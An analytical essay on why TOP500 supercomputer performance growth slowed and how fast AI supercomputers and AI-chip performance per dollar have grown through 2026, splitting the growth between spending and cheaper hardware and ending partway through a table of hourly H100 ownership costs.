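The table's figures for 1993 and 2018 come from Strohmaier (2018), *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List*, and those for November 2026 come from Tom's Hardware (2026), *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. The growth rates are calculated from these figures.

| | First place | Last place | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 (FLOP/s) | 6.0 × 10¹⁰ | 4.2 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹² |
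| June 2018 (FLOP/s) | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 7.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| November 2026 (FLOP/s) | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.9 × 10¹⁵ | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Growth per year, 1993–2018 | 1.79× | 1.77× | 1.74× |
| Growth per year, 2018–2026 | 1.41× | 1.18× | 1.39× |

The slowdown began well before 2018. Strohmaier dates the break to June 2008 in the last-place series and June 2013 in total performance. Before the break, total performance grew by a factor of about 1.87 a year, or a thousandfold in 11 years. Growth then slowed to a factor of about 1.41 a year, a pace at which a thousandfold increase takes 20 years.

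Fulton (2020), in *Top500*, gives these rates as "180 percent" and "140 percent" annually, meaning that each year's performance was 1.8 or 1.4 times the previous year's. A reader could mistake the first figure for a 180% increase, which would nearly triple performance every year. That would come to more than 80,000-fold growth in 11 years, but Fulton reports a thousandfold.

Writers also disagree about whether performance on the list now grows more slowly than Moore's law. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, said that it did. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC*, find that growth since 2013 fits Moore's law exactly. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of doubling time. The TOP500 organisers take Moore's law to mean a doubling every 18 months, or growth of 1.59 times a year, while Benhari and colleagues use two years, which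 gives 1.41.

The 2024 paper by the same group reports that HPL performance doubled every 1.87 years on average, or grew by a factor of 1.45 a year. The leading machine's score grew faster over the whole history of the list, from 59.7 billion FLOP/s in 1993 to 1.194 exaflop/s in 2023. That is a 20-million-fold increase, or a factor of about 1.74 a year. The pace since 2013 has been much closer to 1.45.

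The growth rate of the top score on the list depends heavily on the years chosen. In Benhari and colleagues' data, it rose 13-fold from 2010 to 2014, fourfold from 2014 to 2018 and almost eightfold from 2018 to 2022. The average score for the whole list rose 7.1-fold, 4.6-fold and 3.4-fold over the same periods. Growth in the top score therefore picked up again after 2018, while growth in the average continued to slow.

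### Fewer extra processors

Strohmaier and colleagues looked for the cause by examining the number of processors in each new system separately from the performance of each processor. They left out machines with accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs that work alongside an ordinary processor and do most of the arithmetic.

| Growth per year | Before 2008 | 2008–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors per system | 1.29× | 1.07× |
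| Performance per processor | 1.45× | 1.45× |
| Product of the two | 1.87× | 1.55× |

The products are close to the growth measured on the list, which was 1.91 times a year before 2008 and 1.55 times a year for last place afterwards. Growth slowed because buyers were adding processors less quickly. Each processor kept improving as fast as before, because manufacturers added cores when they could no longer make a single core much faster. Adding processors accounted for about two-fifths of the doublings in performance before 2008 and about a seventh afterwards.

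This is good evidence that slower improvement in processors did not cause the first slowdown. It is weaker evidence about value for money, because a processor with more cores may cost more and use more electricity, in which case a buyer with the same budget gets fewer of them. The study also ends in 2015 and leaves out the accelerated machines that now make up most of the list.

By 2019 Strohmaier was putting more emphasis on the end of Dennard scaling. According to The Next Platform (2019), he argued that commercial buyers near the bottom of the list reacted almost at once. They were used to large improvements, so when a new machine offered less, they delayed buying it or bought a smaller one. Government laboratories, which have fairly stable annual budgets, could save for an extra year or two and then buy a larger machine, which hid the slowdown until 2013. The organisers had already said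 in a statement quoted by The Register (2014) that very large installations up to June 2013 had offset slower growth at the bottom.

Saving up in this way can raise growth only temporarily. A laboratory that replaces its machine every six years instead of every four can spend 50% more on each one, but it would have to extend the interval to nine years to get the same boost again. The Next Platform adds that GPUs probably filled part of the gap, and that the switch to them also happens only once.

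Electricity was another limit. Feldman reports that the largest power draw on the list rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 megawatts in 2017 (the article prints kilowatts, evidently by mistake). A centre already using all its available power can expand only by building a larger facility, waiting for more efficient chips or renting capacity elsewhere.

Two other explanations implied that growth would recover. According to Fulton, Strohmaier linked the 2013 break to an economic downturn that led research institutions to postpone replacements by at least two years. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* suggested that some buyers were delaying purchases until the first exaflop machines were proven, though it attributed the longer slowdown to Dennard scaling. The economy recovered and the exaflop machines arrived. But from November 2020, when the total stood at 2.43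 exaflop/s, to November 2026, the total grew by about 1.42 times a year, almost exactly the rate since 2013. A lasting change in what buyers can get for their money fits this record better than a temporary delay.

### Larger machines or better value?

Growth in performance equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar. The TOP500 tables don't include prices, but they include power consumption for most leading machines. We can use power as a rough guide to a machine's size, and performance per watt as a rough guide to how much the technology has improved. The figures below come from Strohmaier's 2018 slides and TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

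| Machine | HPL (petaflop/s) | Power (megawatts) | Billion FLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, as listed in June 2018 | 122 | 8.8 | 13.9 |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 24.6 | 55.0 |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 29.7 | 60.9 |
| LineShine | 2,198 | 42.2 | 52.1 |

El Capitan is about 15 times as fast as Summit was at its debut. It uses 3.4 times the power and delivers 4.4 times the performance per watt, so better technology contributed somewhat more to the speedup than size did. Almost all of the efficiency gain came between Summit and Frontier. El Capitan delivers only 11% more performance per watt than Frontier. LineShine took first place but is less efficient than El Capitan, delivering 22% more performance for 42% more power.

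The energy efficiency of the best machines has also stalled. According to Benhari and colleagues, the best result rose from 4.5 billion FLOP/s per watt in late 2013 to 65.4 billion in 2023, an increase of about 31% a year. The leader in 2026, a small French system called KAIROS, reaches 73.3 billion, an increase of only about 4% a year since 2023. The ten most efficient systems in the June 2026 list all use one of three chip families: Nvidia's H100, the closely related GH200, or AMD's MI300A.

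Performance per watt affects running costs but is a poor guide to purchase price. Market data allows a rough estimate of how much performance each dollar buys. Feldman cites two forecasts from 2017, in which spending on supercomputer servers would grow by 4.7% or 5.8% a year. If spending did grow by about 5% a year while total performance grew by 41%, each dollar bought about 34% more performance every year, before inflation. Better value would then be the main source of growth since 2013. The estimate is weak because it relies on forecasts instead of actual sales and includes many machines too small for the list, but it is consistent with Strohmaier's account of steady laboratory budgets. Power use trebled between Summit and El Capitan, but this could happen with steady budgets too, since centres can buy larger machines if they buy them less often.

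### Older machines and missing ones

Systems on the list have become older as purchases have become rarer. Until 2012, about 190 of the 500 systems were new in each edition. At that rate, a system stays on the list for about 16 months, and the average system has been there for about 8 months, close to Strohmaier's figure of 7.6 months for the historical average age. The Next Platform reports that the average doubled to more than 15 months between 2008 and 2013.

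Turnover has fallen much further since then. Benhari and colleagues count about 100 new systems a year since 2020, and at that rate a system stays on the list for about five years. Their average stay of 1.4 years covers the list's whole history, including the many short-lived entries of its early years. Turnover can also differ greatly between the top and bottom of a single edition. In November 2023, 9 of the top 25 machines (36%) were new, compared with 8% of the other 475, according to ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023).

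A machine leaves the list when 500 others are faster, but it can still be useful. Benhari and colleagues put the usual working life at five to seven years, after which owners upgrade, repurpose or dismantle the system. Even when well over a third of the list turned over every six months, most of the displaced machines probably had years of work left.

Low turnover also reflects who chooses to take part, since entry is voluntary. Owners report their own results, with almost no independent checks. Benhari and colleagues describe the list as fairly complete at first but much less so in the past ten years, mainly because most of the largest cloud companies do not enter their systems. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is an exception. ServeTheHome also says submitters' interest has waned for years.

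The number of Chinese systems on the TOP500 list fell from 212 in November 2020, more than any other country had (TOP500, 2020), to 18 in November 2026, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). Older Chinese entries dropped off and almost no new ones replaced them. China had not stopped building supercomputers, though. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that the country was known to have several machines of around an exaflop or more that did not appear in the rankings. The lack of new Chinese entries must account for some of the fall in turnover. It probably also accounts for some of the slow growth in the performance of the last-place system since 2018, because fewer new systems were raising the threshold for making the list.

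One owner's decision to submit a machine to the list can also change the reported total considerably. The total rose from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflop/s between November 2025 and June 2026, and LineShine alone supplied nearly 60% of the increase. If its owners had kept it off the list, as other Chinese centres have done with their largest machines, the reported growth would have been less than half as large, even though the same computers would have existed.

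### The November 2026 list

The latest TOP500 list looks almost unchanged. Its total performance rose 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s. The top ten, led by LineShine, stayed the same. Only 27 systems were new, which TOP500 calls the lowest number ever recorded "by a wide margin". At that pace, it would take more than nine years to replace all 500 systems. The most powerful newcomer, South Korea's Hanggang, entered in 12th place.

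Scores changed more lower down the list. The score needed to enter rose by 7.3%, and the 50th machine's score rose by 12%. Over the full year, the total grew by 31%, or by about 16% without LineShine.

The organisers deny that technology has slowed. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), they say that "growth has indeed shifted toward AI factories", meaning very large AI data centres. They cite the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. ITPro adds that AI companies are buying so much memory and other hardware that everyone else struggles to get it.

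These are two separate claims. Computing may be growing as fast as ever in places the list does not cover, or AI buyers may be preventing laboratories from getting machines they would otherwise have bought. The Epoch AI estimate supports the first claim. If the second is true, there should be laboratories that have money and approved plans but face higher prices or longer waits for chips. If the problem were technology, chips would be available but would offer too little improvement to justify replacing a working machine.

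AI demand can't explain the longer slowdown, which began well before the current boom in AI data centres. Growth slowed in 2008 and again in 2013, and the November 2020 edition set a record for the fewest new systems. Demand for AI chips may well explain why 2026 is so much worse than earlier years, but growth had slowed to about 1.4 times a year long before then.

The stalled efficiency figures suggest a technical change as well, though perhaps only in 64-bit arithmetic. The TOP500 organisers also publish results for HPL-MxP, a benchmark that solves the same kind of problem as HPL mostly in lower precision and then refines the answer to 64-bit accuracy. In 2021, Selene, a machine with Nvidia A100 chips, ran HPL-MxP 9.9 times as fast as ordinary HPL. By June 2026, a SoftBank system with Nvidia's newer B200 chips ran it 24.4 times as fast. The comparison is imperfect because the ratio varies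 widely even among machines with similar chips, and it is only 7.9 for JUPITER Booster, whose chips are newer than Selene's. But the increase from Selene to the SoftBank system is what one would expect if chip designers were devoting more of each new chip to the number formats that AI uses and less to the 64-bit format that HPL measures.

The next government supercomputers should make the causes easier to separate. If chips reach laboratories later than planned but perform far more than 73 billion FLOP/s per watt in 64-bit arithmetic, the shortage was holding the laboratories back. If the new machines barely improve on that figure while their lower-precision performance keeps rising, chip designers have prioritized AI. If both stall, that would suggest the technology itself is slowing, which would affect AI companies too.

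## How fast have AI supercomputers grown, and who paid for it?

Companies rarely submit the machines that train AI models to the TOP500 list, so researchers have compiled a separate record from public reports. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers that started running between 2019 and early 2025. The performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, while total performance on the TOP500 list grew about 1.4-fold. Cheaper computing accounts for roughly 30% of the growth in the AI machines' performance. The rest came from larger budgets, as the hardware cost of a leading machine almost doubled each year.

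### Finding the machines

The researchers counted a system as an AI supercomputer if its AI chips were on one campus and it opened with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading machine at the time. They ran Google searches for every 12-day period from 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to extract system names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, and checked the candidates by hand. They also used company announcements, TOP500 entries and Epoch AI's list of notable AI models.

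They calculated growth rates from a much smaller group of 57 machines, each of which ranked among the world's ten most powerful when it started running. For each machine they recorded or estimated the number of chips, theoretical peak performance in 16-bit arithmetic, hardware cost and power demand. They then fitted an exponential trend to each quantity across the group.

The full dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and covers it unevenly. It includes 20–37% of the H100s Nvidia had made by the end of 2024, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, which Google uses itself and seldom publicises. It has about 43% of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. A few missing giant clusters could distort a trend based on the top ten, though a thousand missing small ones would not. The researchers could match only about half of the 25 largest known training runs to a machine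 in their data.

### More chips, and dearer ones

| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to early 2025 | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit peak) | 2.54× | 2.35–2.74 |
| Number of chips | 1.60× | 1.45–1.78 |
| Performance per chip | 1.60× | 1.49–1.71 |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.92× | 1.76–2.11 |
| Power demand | 1.95× | 1.77–2.15 |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43 |

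The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, which multiplies to the 2.5-fold total. Higher spending contributed more to this growth than better technology did, because the better chips also cost more. Hardware cost grew 1.92-fold a year and the number of chips only 1.60-fold, so the cost per chip, including its share of the servers and network, rose by about 20% a year. Since performance per chip rose by 60%, performance per dollar rose by about a third a year.

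Power demand per chip, including cooling and other equipment, also rose, by about 22% a year. Performance per watt still improved by 34% a year, almost entirely because the chips became more efficient. Pilz and colleagues estimate that better buildings contributed less than 5% a year, because data centres already wasted little power on cooling and voltage conversion.

### Splitting the growth between spending and cheaper computing

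Dividing the growth in performance by the growth in cost gives the growth in performance per dollar:

2.54 / 1.92 = 1.32

Performance grew 2.54-fold a year while spending grew 1.92-fold, so hardware performance per dollar rose by about 32% a year. Total performance is spending multiplied by performance per dollar, so counting doublings gives a fair comparison of their contributions. Performance doubled about 1.34 times a year and spending about 0.94 times, so higher spending accounted for 70% of the growth and cheaper computing for the other 30%.

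On these trends, a buyer with a constant budget could have bought a machine about five times as powerful after six years. Buyers of leading machines raised their budgets about fiftyfold over the same period and got about 270 times the performance.

Pilz and colleagues also estimated performance per dollar directly, from the costs and speeds of individual machines. By this estimate it grew 36% a year, with a confidence interval of 29% to 42%, which would raise the share of performance growth due to cheaper computing to about a third.

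### How firm is the 70%?

Most of the cost figures are estimates. Owners of public machines often publish what they paid, but companies seldom do. For machines without a published price, the researchers multiplied the number of chips by the latest known chip price, added 64% for the rest of each server, then 23% for the network between servers, and took off 15% for a bulk discount. By this formula, a $20,000 chip adds about $34,000 to the cost of a machine. The researchers expect the true cost to be within a factor of three of their estimate in 90% of cases.

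An error of that size matters less for the trend than for any single machine. If every estimate were half the true cost, the growth rate of costs would be the same. Spending's share of the growth would change only if the error changed over time. If the estimates were right in 2019 but only half the true cost by early 2025, spending would account for about 82% of the growth. If they were instead twice the true cost by 2025, its share would be about 58%.

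The choice of machines and of number format also affects the result:

| Comparison | Growth in performance | Growth in hardware cost | Share due to spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading machines, 16-bit, per year | 2.54× | 1.92× | 70% |
| Leading company machines, 16-bit, per year | 2.69× | 2.06× | 73% |
| Leading machines, fastest of 32-, 16- and 8-bit, per year | 2.55× | 1.76× | 60% |
| Summit (2019) to Colossus (2025), in total | 57× | 35× | 88% |

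The last row compares the most powerful machine at each end of the period. Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 Nvidia chips, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, had 200,000 chips by March 2025 and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. (The paper's table gives Summit's 16-bit peak as about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A footnote has 10¹⁹, which would make Colossus only about six times as fast, when the same page puts the ratio at more than 50.)

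On this comparison, performance per dollar improved by only about 8% a year. But Summit was unusually cheap. According to a report that Pilz and colleagues cite, Summit's owner bought the chips at close to half price, and companies have tended to pay 1.5 to 2 times as much as national laboratories. If a company had paid that much more for all of Summit, spending would account for 71% to 78% of the growth, much closer to the other estimates.

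Cheaper computing has its largest share in the third row, because that row counts the extra speed of newer chips at 8-bit precision. That speed is worth paying for only if developers can train good models with 8-bit numbers. Developers were moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training during this period, but they seldom disclose which format they use, and the researchers could not tell when 8-bit training became common. The true figure is probably between those in the 16-bit and 8-bit rows.

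All of these figures use theoretical peak performance. If larger machines spend more time waiting for data, useful performance per dollar has risen by less than 32% a year. Chips with the same peak can also perform differently in practice. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis judged AMD's MI300X less useful than Nvidia's H100 for large-scale training, despite the MI300X's higher theoretical speed, because AMD's software was weaker.

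The costs exclude buildings and electricity. The paper uses a rough figure of $10 billion per gigawatt for data centres, so one for Colossus, which needs about 300 megawatts, would add about $3 billion to the $7 billion spent on hardware. But including buildings would hardly change the split, because power demand grew at almost the same rate as hardware cost.

Spending is the larger factor in every version of the calculation, with a share of about 60% to 90%. This pattern is much more certain than the exact figure of 70%.

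### From governments to companies

Governments owned the largest AI supercomputers in 2019. Summit and Sierra belonged to the US Department of Energy, which had bought them for many kinds of research. Companies held less than 40% of the performance in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% by 2025. The real shift may have been larger, since companies disclose fewer of their machines than governments do.

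The performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, and that of the leading public ones grew 1.9-fold. If both groups grew at the same rate, a gap that wide would appear by chance only about 2% of the time. Companies increased their chip counts by 82% a year, faster than the trend for both groups combined, while performance per chip rose by 50% a year. By March 2025, El Capitan, the most powerful public machine, had 22% of the peak 16-bit performance of Colossus. El Capitan and its predecessor, Frontier, each cost about $600 million, less than a tenth as much as Colossus.

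Even the public AI machines grew faster than the TOP500 list, which grew about 1.45-fold a year. (A footnote in the paper misprints this rate as 2.35, nearly the rate for the AI machines.) Public budgets grew slowly, so much of this difference must come from the chips. Designers added circuits for multiplying matrices at low precision, which raised 16-bit performance much faster than 64-bit performance.

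Pilz and colleagues explain the companies' spending as a cycle. Products such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and GitHub's programming assistant Copilot showed that large models could have commercial uses. Investors then paid for larger machines, which produced better models, and those attracted more users and investment. As this spending grew, Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing products rose from $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after, according to Epoch AI's summary of the company's accounts.

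A few companies now do most of the buying. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Developers often train their models on machines that another company bought. In Epoch AI's list of the largest sites, Amazon owns the New Carlisle data centre that Anthropic uses, and Oracle owns the Abilene site that serves OpenAI. Anthropic also now uses Colossus, which belongs to xAI (listed as SpaceXAI). An AI developer can therefore rent a machine worth tens of billions of dollars instead of buying it, as long as its customers and investors cover the rent.

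### The largest sites since 2025

The record has changed hands repeatedly since the paper's data ended. The figures below are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same peak 8-bit performance. All are from Epoch AI, and the last is from its *Trends in AI* page, updated in November 2026.

| Date | Largest known AI data centre | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus | 100,000 |
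| February 2025 | Colossus | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,500,000 |

Colossus 2 has 7.5 times the capacity that Colossus had about 20 months earlier. Epoch AI fitted a trend of 3.3-fold growth a year to the ten record-holders between August 2024 and May 2026. This may not be faster than the 2.7-fold growth of company machines in the earlier data, because Epoch AI's estimates of capacity and opening dates are uncertain. When its researchers varied them at random, 90% of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. The number format also affects the comparison. Epoch AI measured 8-bit performance, and Pilz and colleagues found growth of 3.0-fold a year for company machines when they used the fastest available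 format.

The size of the largest AI supercomputer has at least kept up with the old trend. Pilz and colleagues projected that it would reach about 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, and Prometheus was already 50% larger than that at the end of May. Growth is uneven, though, because each record depends on a single construction project. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

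Most of the growth in computing capacity still comes from larger sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, growing about 2.3-fold a year. If computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, performance per watt improved by a little over 40% a year. On those figures, more power accounts for about 70% of the doublings in computing capacity and better efficiency for 30%. These estimates are approximate because the site with the most power doesn't always have the most computing capacity.

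Few cost estimates exist for the newer sites. Epoch AI put New Carlisle's capital cost at $35 billion when it had about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 for each. Colossus also comes to $50,000 per H100-equivalent after adding $3 billion for its building. On these estimates, New Carlisle's greater capacity came entirely from higher spending. The comparison is complicated by the fact that New Carlisle's owner, Amazon, designs its own AI chips, and both costs are uncertain enough that the price per H100-equivalent could have fallen substantially.

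### Computing sold each quarter

Sales of AI chips are a better guide to the whole industry than a record-breaking site, which may be an exception. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei, which together supply most of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia chips from Nvidia's revenue, chip prices and what its executives say about sales of each model.

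The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived and developers were rushing to compete with ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026. Other suppliers were still growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

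The sales data provide a second check on how much of the growth came from spending and how much from cheaper computing. Epoch AI's chip-by-chip estimates from January 2026 add up to about 91,000 H100-equivalents sold in the last quarter of 2022, for $2.8 billion, and 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023, for $12.6 billion. Over that year, the computing power sold grew 5.9-fold and spending grew 4.5-fold, so spending accounts for about 84% of the growth.

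Cheaper computing has probably contributed more since then. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, though this figure needs checking against other price series. If that rate has held since 2024, spending on chips has grown about 1.7-fold a year after inflation and accounts for about 56% of the growth in computing power sold.

If chip sales grow steadily at 2.5-fold a year, the total ever sold grows at the same rate, and 60% of it is always less than a year old. The largest site can grow faster than this for a while if owners concentrate more of their new chips in one place, but not indefinitely, because one site can't hold more chips than the industry makes. ITPro reports that the 96 sites Epoch AI tracks had 15.8 million H100-equivalents between them in November 2026. Colossus 2 accounts for less than a tenth of that, so for now there is plenty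 of room for more concentration.

Peak arithmetic speed also doesn't fully measure what the new chips can do. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Its index of agent capacity includes how fast the chips read memory and exchange data.

### Why training runs have grown fastest

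According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. That annual rate is about twice the rate for computing power sold, and higher than the rate in any data series for individual machines.

Training compute has grown faster than supercomputer performance, mainly because training runs have also become longer. Pilz and colleagues used an earlier estimate that training compute grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The performance of companies' supercomputers in the fastest number format grew 3.0-fold a year, and the length of the ten largest training runs grew 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 4.2. Runs can't keep getting longer forever, because a model that takes several years to train will be outdated by the time it is finished.

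Developers can also devote more of a machine to a single run. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company machines had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs needed. The rest was available for experiments, smaller models and users. The performance needed for training runs grew 3.4-fold a year, while the performance of the machines grew 3.0-fold, but this difference could be due to chance.

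Training compute has grown fivefold a year, while Epoch AI finds that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Higher spending therefore accounts for about 78% of the growth in training compute. That share is larger than for the machines themselves because a developer that uses a machine for longer has to pay for the extra time.

The growth of AI supercomputers has greatly reduced the time needed to match an existing model's training compute. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A machine the size of Colossus in early 2025, running at 40% utilisation, would need about 73 days to do that much computation. One with the capacity of Colossus 2 would need about ten days at the same utilisation, if its owner could use the entire site for one job.

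## Has a unit of compute become cheaper?

Grace (2017), writing for the research group AI Impacts, found that computing was still getting cheaper, but more slowly than before. For a couple of decades, it had become ten times cheaper about every four years. On her figures, the same improvement now took about twelve years. The annual increase in how much computing a dollar buys had fallen from about 78% to about 21%. People who forecast AI often assume that hardware will keep getting cheaper at its usual rate.

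She used two sources, the theoretical GPU speeds listed on Wikipedia and the company Passmark's results from its own benchmark. Neither was very good, and she called the finding tentative. Published prices and speeds often contradicted each other, and an error of about threefold could hide all the progress made over only a few years. Her recent figures for the price of compute also tended to be much lower than older trends would have predicted, even though they showed slower progress. She suspected that converting one measure of performance into another caused part of the problem.

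Data on AI chips show a smaller slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. That is about 32% a year, the same rate that the costs of leading AI supercomputers imply. At that rate, computing becomes ten times cheaper in a little over eight years. Nvidia's flagship chip rose in price from $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) to $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but the H100 did 17 times as much computation per dollar.

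### What buyers got for their money from 2023 to 2025

A trend fitted to chip launches counts each model once, even if hardly anyone bought it. Epoch AI has since published a series that weights 24 chips by how much buyers spent on each. For every quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, its researchers calculated:

performance per dollar = combined performance of all chips sold / total paid for them

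On this measure, the average dollar bought about 49% more performance each year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years, and computing would become ten times cheaper in just under six years. The 49% annual gain is much faster than Grace's 21% but well short of the old 78%.

The improvement was very uneven. The averages below come from Epoch AI's quarterly data, on a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100.

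| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Share of spending on Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell.

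The average rose almost entirely because buyers switched chips, not because individual chips became cheaper. Epoch AI uses a single price for nearly every chip model. The exception is the H100 (combined with its close relative the H200), which it prices at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. A GB300, the better of the two Blackwell chips in the data, gave 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100 bought at the 2025 price. Once most buyers had switched, the average rose more slowly, by only 2.5% between the last two quarters of 2025.

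The 49% figure therefore combines one flat stretch and one jump. Epoch AI calculated it by fitting a trend to all twelve quarters, whereas comparing only the first quarter with the last gives about 40% a year. The confidence interval reflects scatter in the quarterly figures, not uncertainty about whether the next generation, Rubin, will bring a jump as large as Blackwell's. Epoch AI's dashboard still showed 49% in November 2026, although the series contains no purchases from that year.

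### Counting operations or counting bits

The series measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Suppose one chip does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second and another does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Both score 16,000 trillion bit-operations a second. Halving the bits and doubling the speed therefore leaves the score unchanged, even though a developer whose model works just as well with 8-bit numbers gets twice as much done.

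The difference between counting operations and counting bits becomes very large over several generations. Epoch AI calculates that a GB300 has about 200 times the performance of a P100, measured in bits, and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, making it about 37 times as cost-effective. The P100's fastest AI format used 16 bits, and the GB300's uses 4. If the 200-fold figure compares those two formats, the GB300 performs about 800 times as many operations a second, or nearly 150 times as many per dollar. That is growth of about 74% a year over the nine years between the chips, compared with 49% for performance per dollar measured in bits.

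Newer chips show the same effect. The GB300's advantage over the H100 grows from 2.33-fold to about 4.7-fold for someone who can move from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers.

Other series hold the number format constant instead. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* counts only 32-bit operations, which makes the arithmetic comparable across chips. But AI developers now do most of their work in shorter formats, and a chip could become twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic without affecting this series.

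Raw operations per dollar probably can't keep growing so much faster than bit-operations per dollar, because the usual number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further.

All these measures also use peak speeds, which leave out how quickly a chip can read its memory or exchange data with other chips. Epoch AI included both factors when it estimated that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold, about 1.8 times the growth in 8-bit computing capacity. The same chips supplied both kinds of capacity, so measures based on arithmetic speed may understate recent progress for companies that mainly run models.

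### How much of the price is profit?

Google's TPU v6e offers the most performance per dollar of any chip in Epoch AI's data, at least on paper, with about 2.5 times as much as Nvidia's GB300.

Much of that advantage comes from Google designing TPUs and paying partners to manufacture them, so its cost is the cost of production plus the partners' margin. Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. Epoch AI warns that its method favors the TPU, because an outside customer would probably have to pay Google more than Google pays its suppliers.

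Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). This means the direct costs of what it sold were about a quarter of the price. If the same proportion applied to an H100 at $26,000, Nvidia would spend about $6,500 to supply it.

With a gap that wide, prices and production costs can move separately for years. If competition cut Nvidia's gross margin to 50% and its costs stayed the same, its prices would halve without any improvement in technology. Even if the margin disappeared, prices could fall only about fourfold, which equals about three and a half years of growth at 49% and could happen only once. A fall that large is very unlikely because Nvidia also pays for chip design and software out of its gross margin.

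Nvidia expected its margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the following quarter. It linked the fall to the early stages of the Rubin rollout, so the forecast is not evidence of a price war.

Margins can also make computing look more expensive when the chips haven't changed. Google has begun selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. Epoch AI plans to use the average price that all TPU customers pay, which will probably be higher than Google's own cost. If it is, TPU performance per dollar will fall in the data, even though Google can still get the chips for the same price as before.

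The relevant price for forecasting is what a particular developer pays. A company that designs its own chips may pay much less for a training run than a rival that buys from Nvidia, and a newcomer usually has to pay a supplier's margin.

### What it costs to own a chip

The price of an AI chip doesn't include the server, network, building and electricity it needs. With the allowances that Pilz and colleagues used for servers, networks and bulk discounts, the installed hardware cost of a $26,000 H100 rises to about $44,600.

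We can turn this into a rough hourly cost. Colossus needs about 1.5 kilowatts for each chip, so at $10 billion per gigawatt, a building costs $15,000 per chip. We assume the building lasts 15 years, electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and investors want a 10% annual return on the money they haven't yet recovered.

| Cost per H100-hour | Chip lasts six years | Chip lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
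| Chip, server and network | $0.85 | $1.70 |
| Building | $0.11 | $0.11 |
| Electricity | $0.12 | $0.12 |
| Return to investors | $0.39 | $0.41 |
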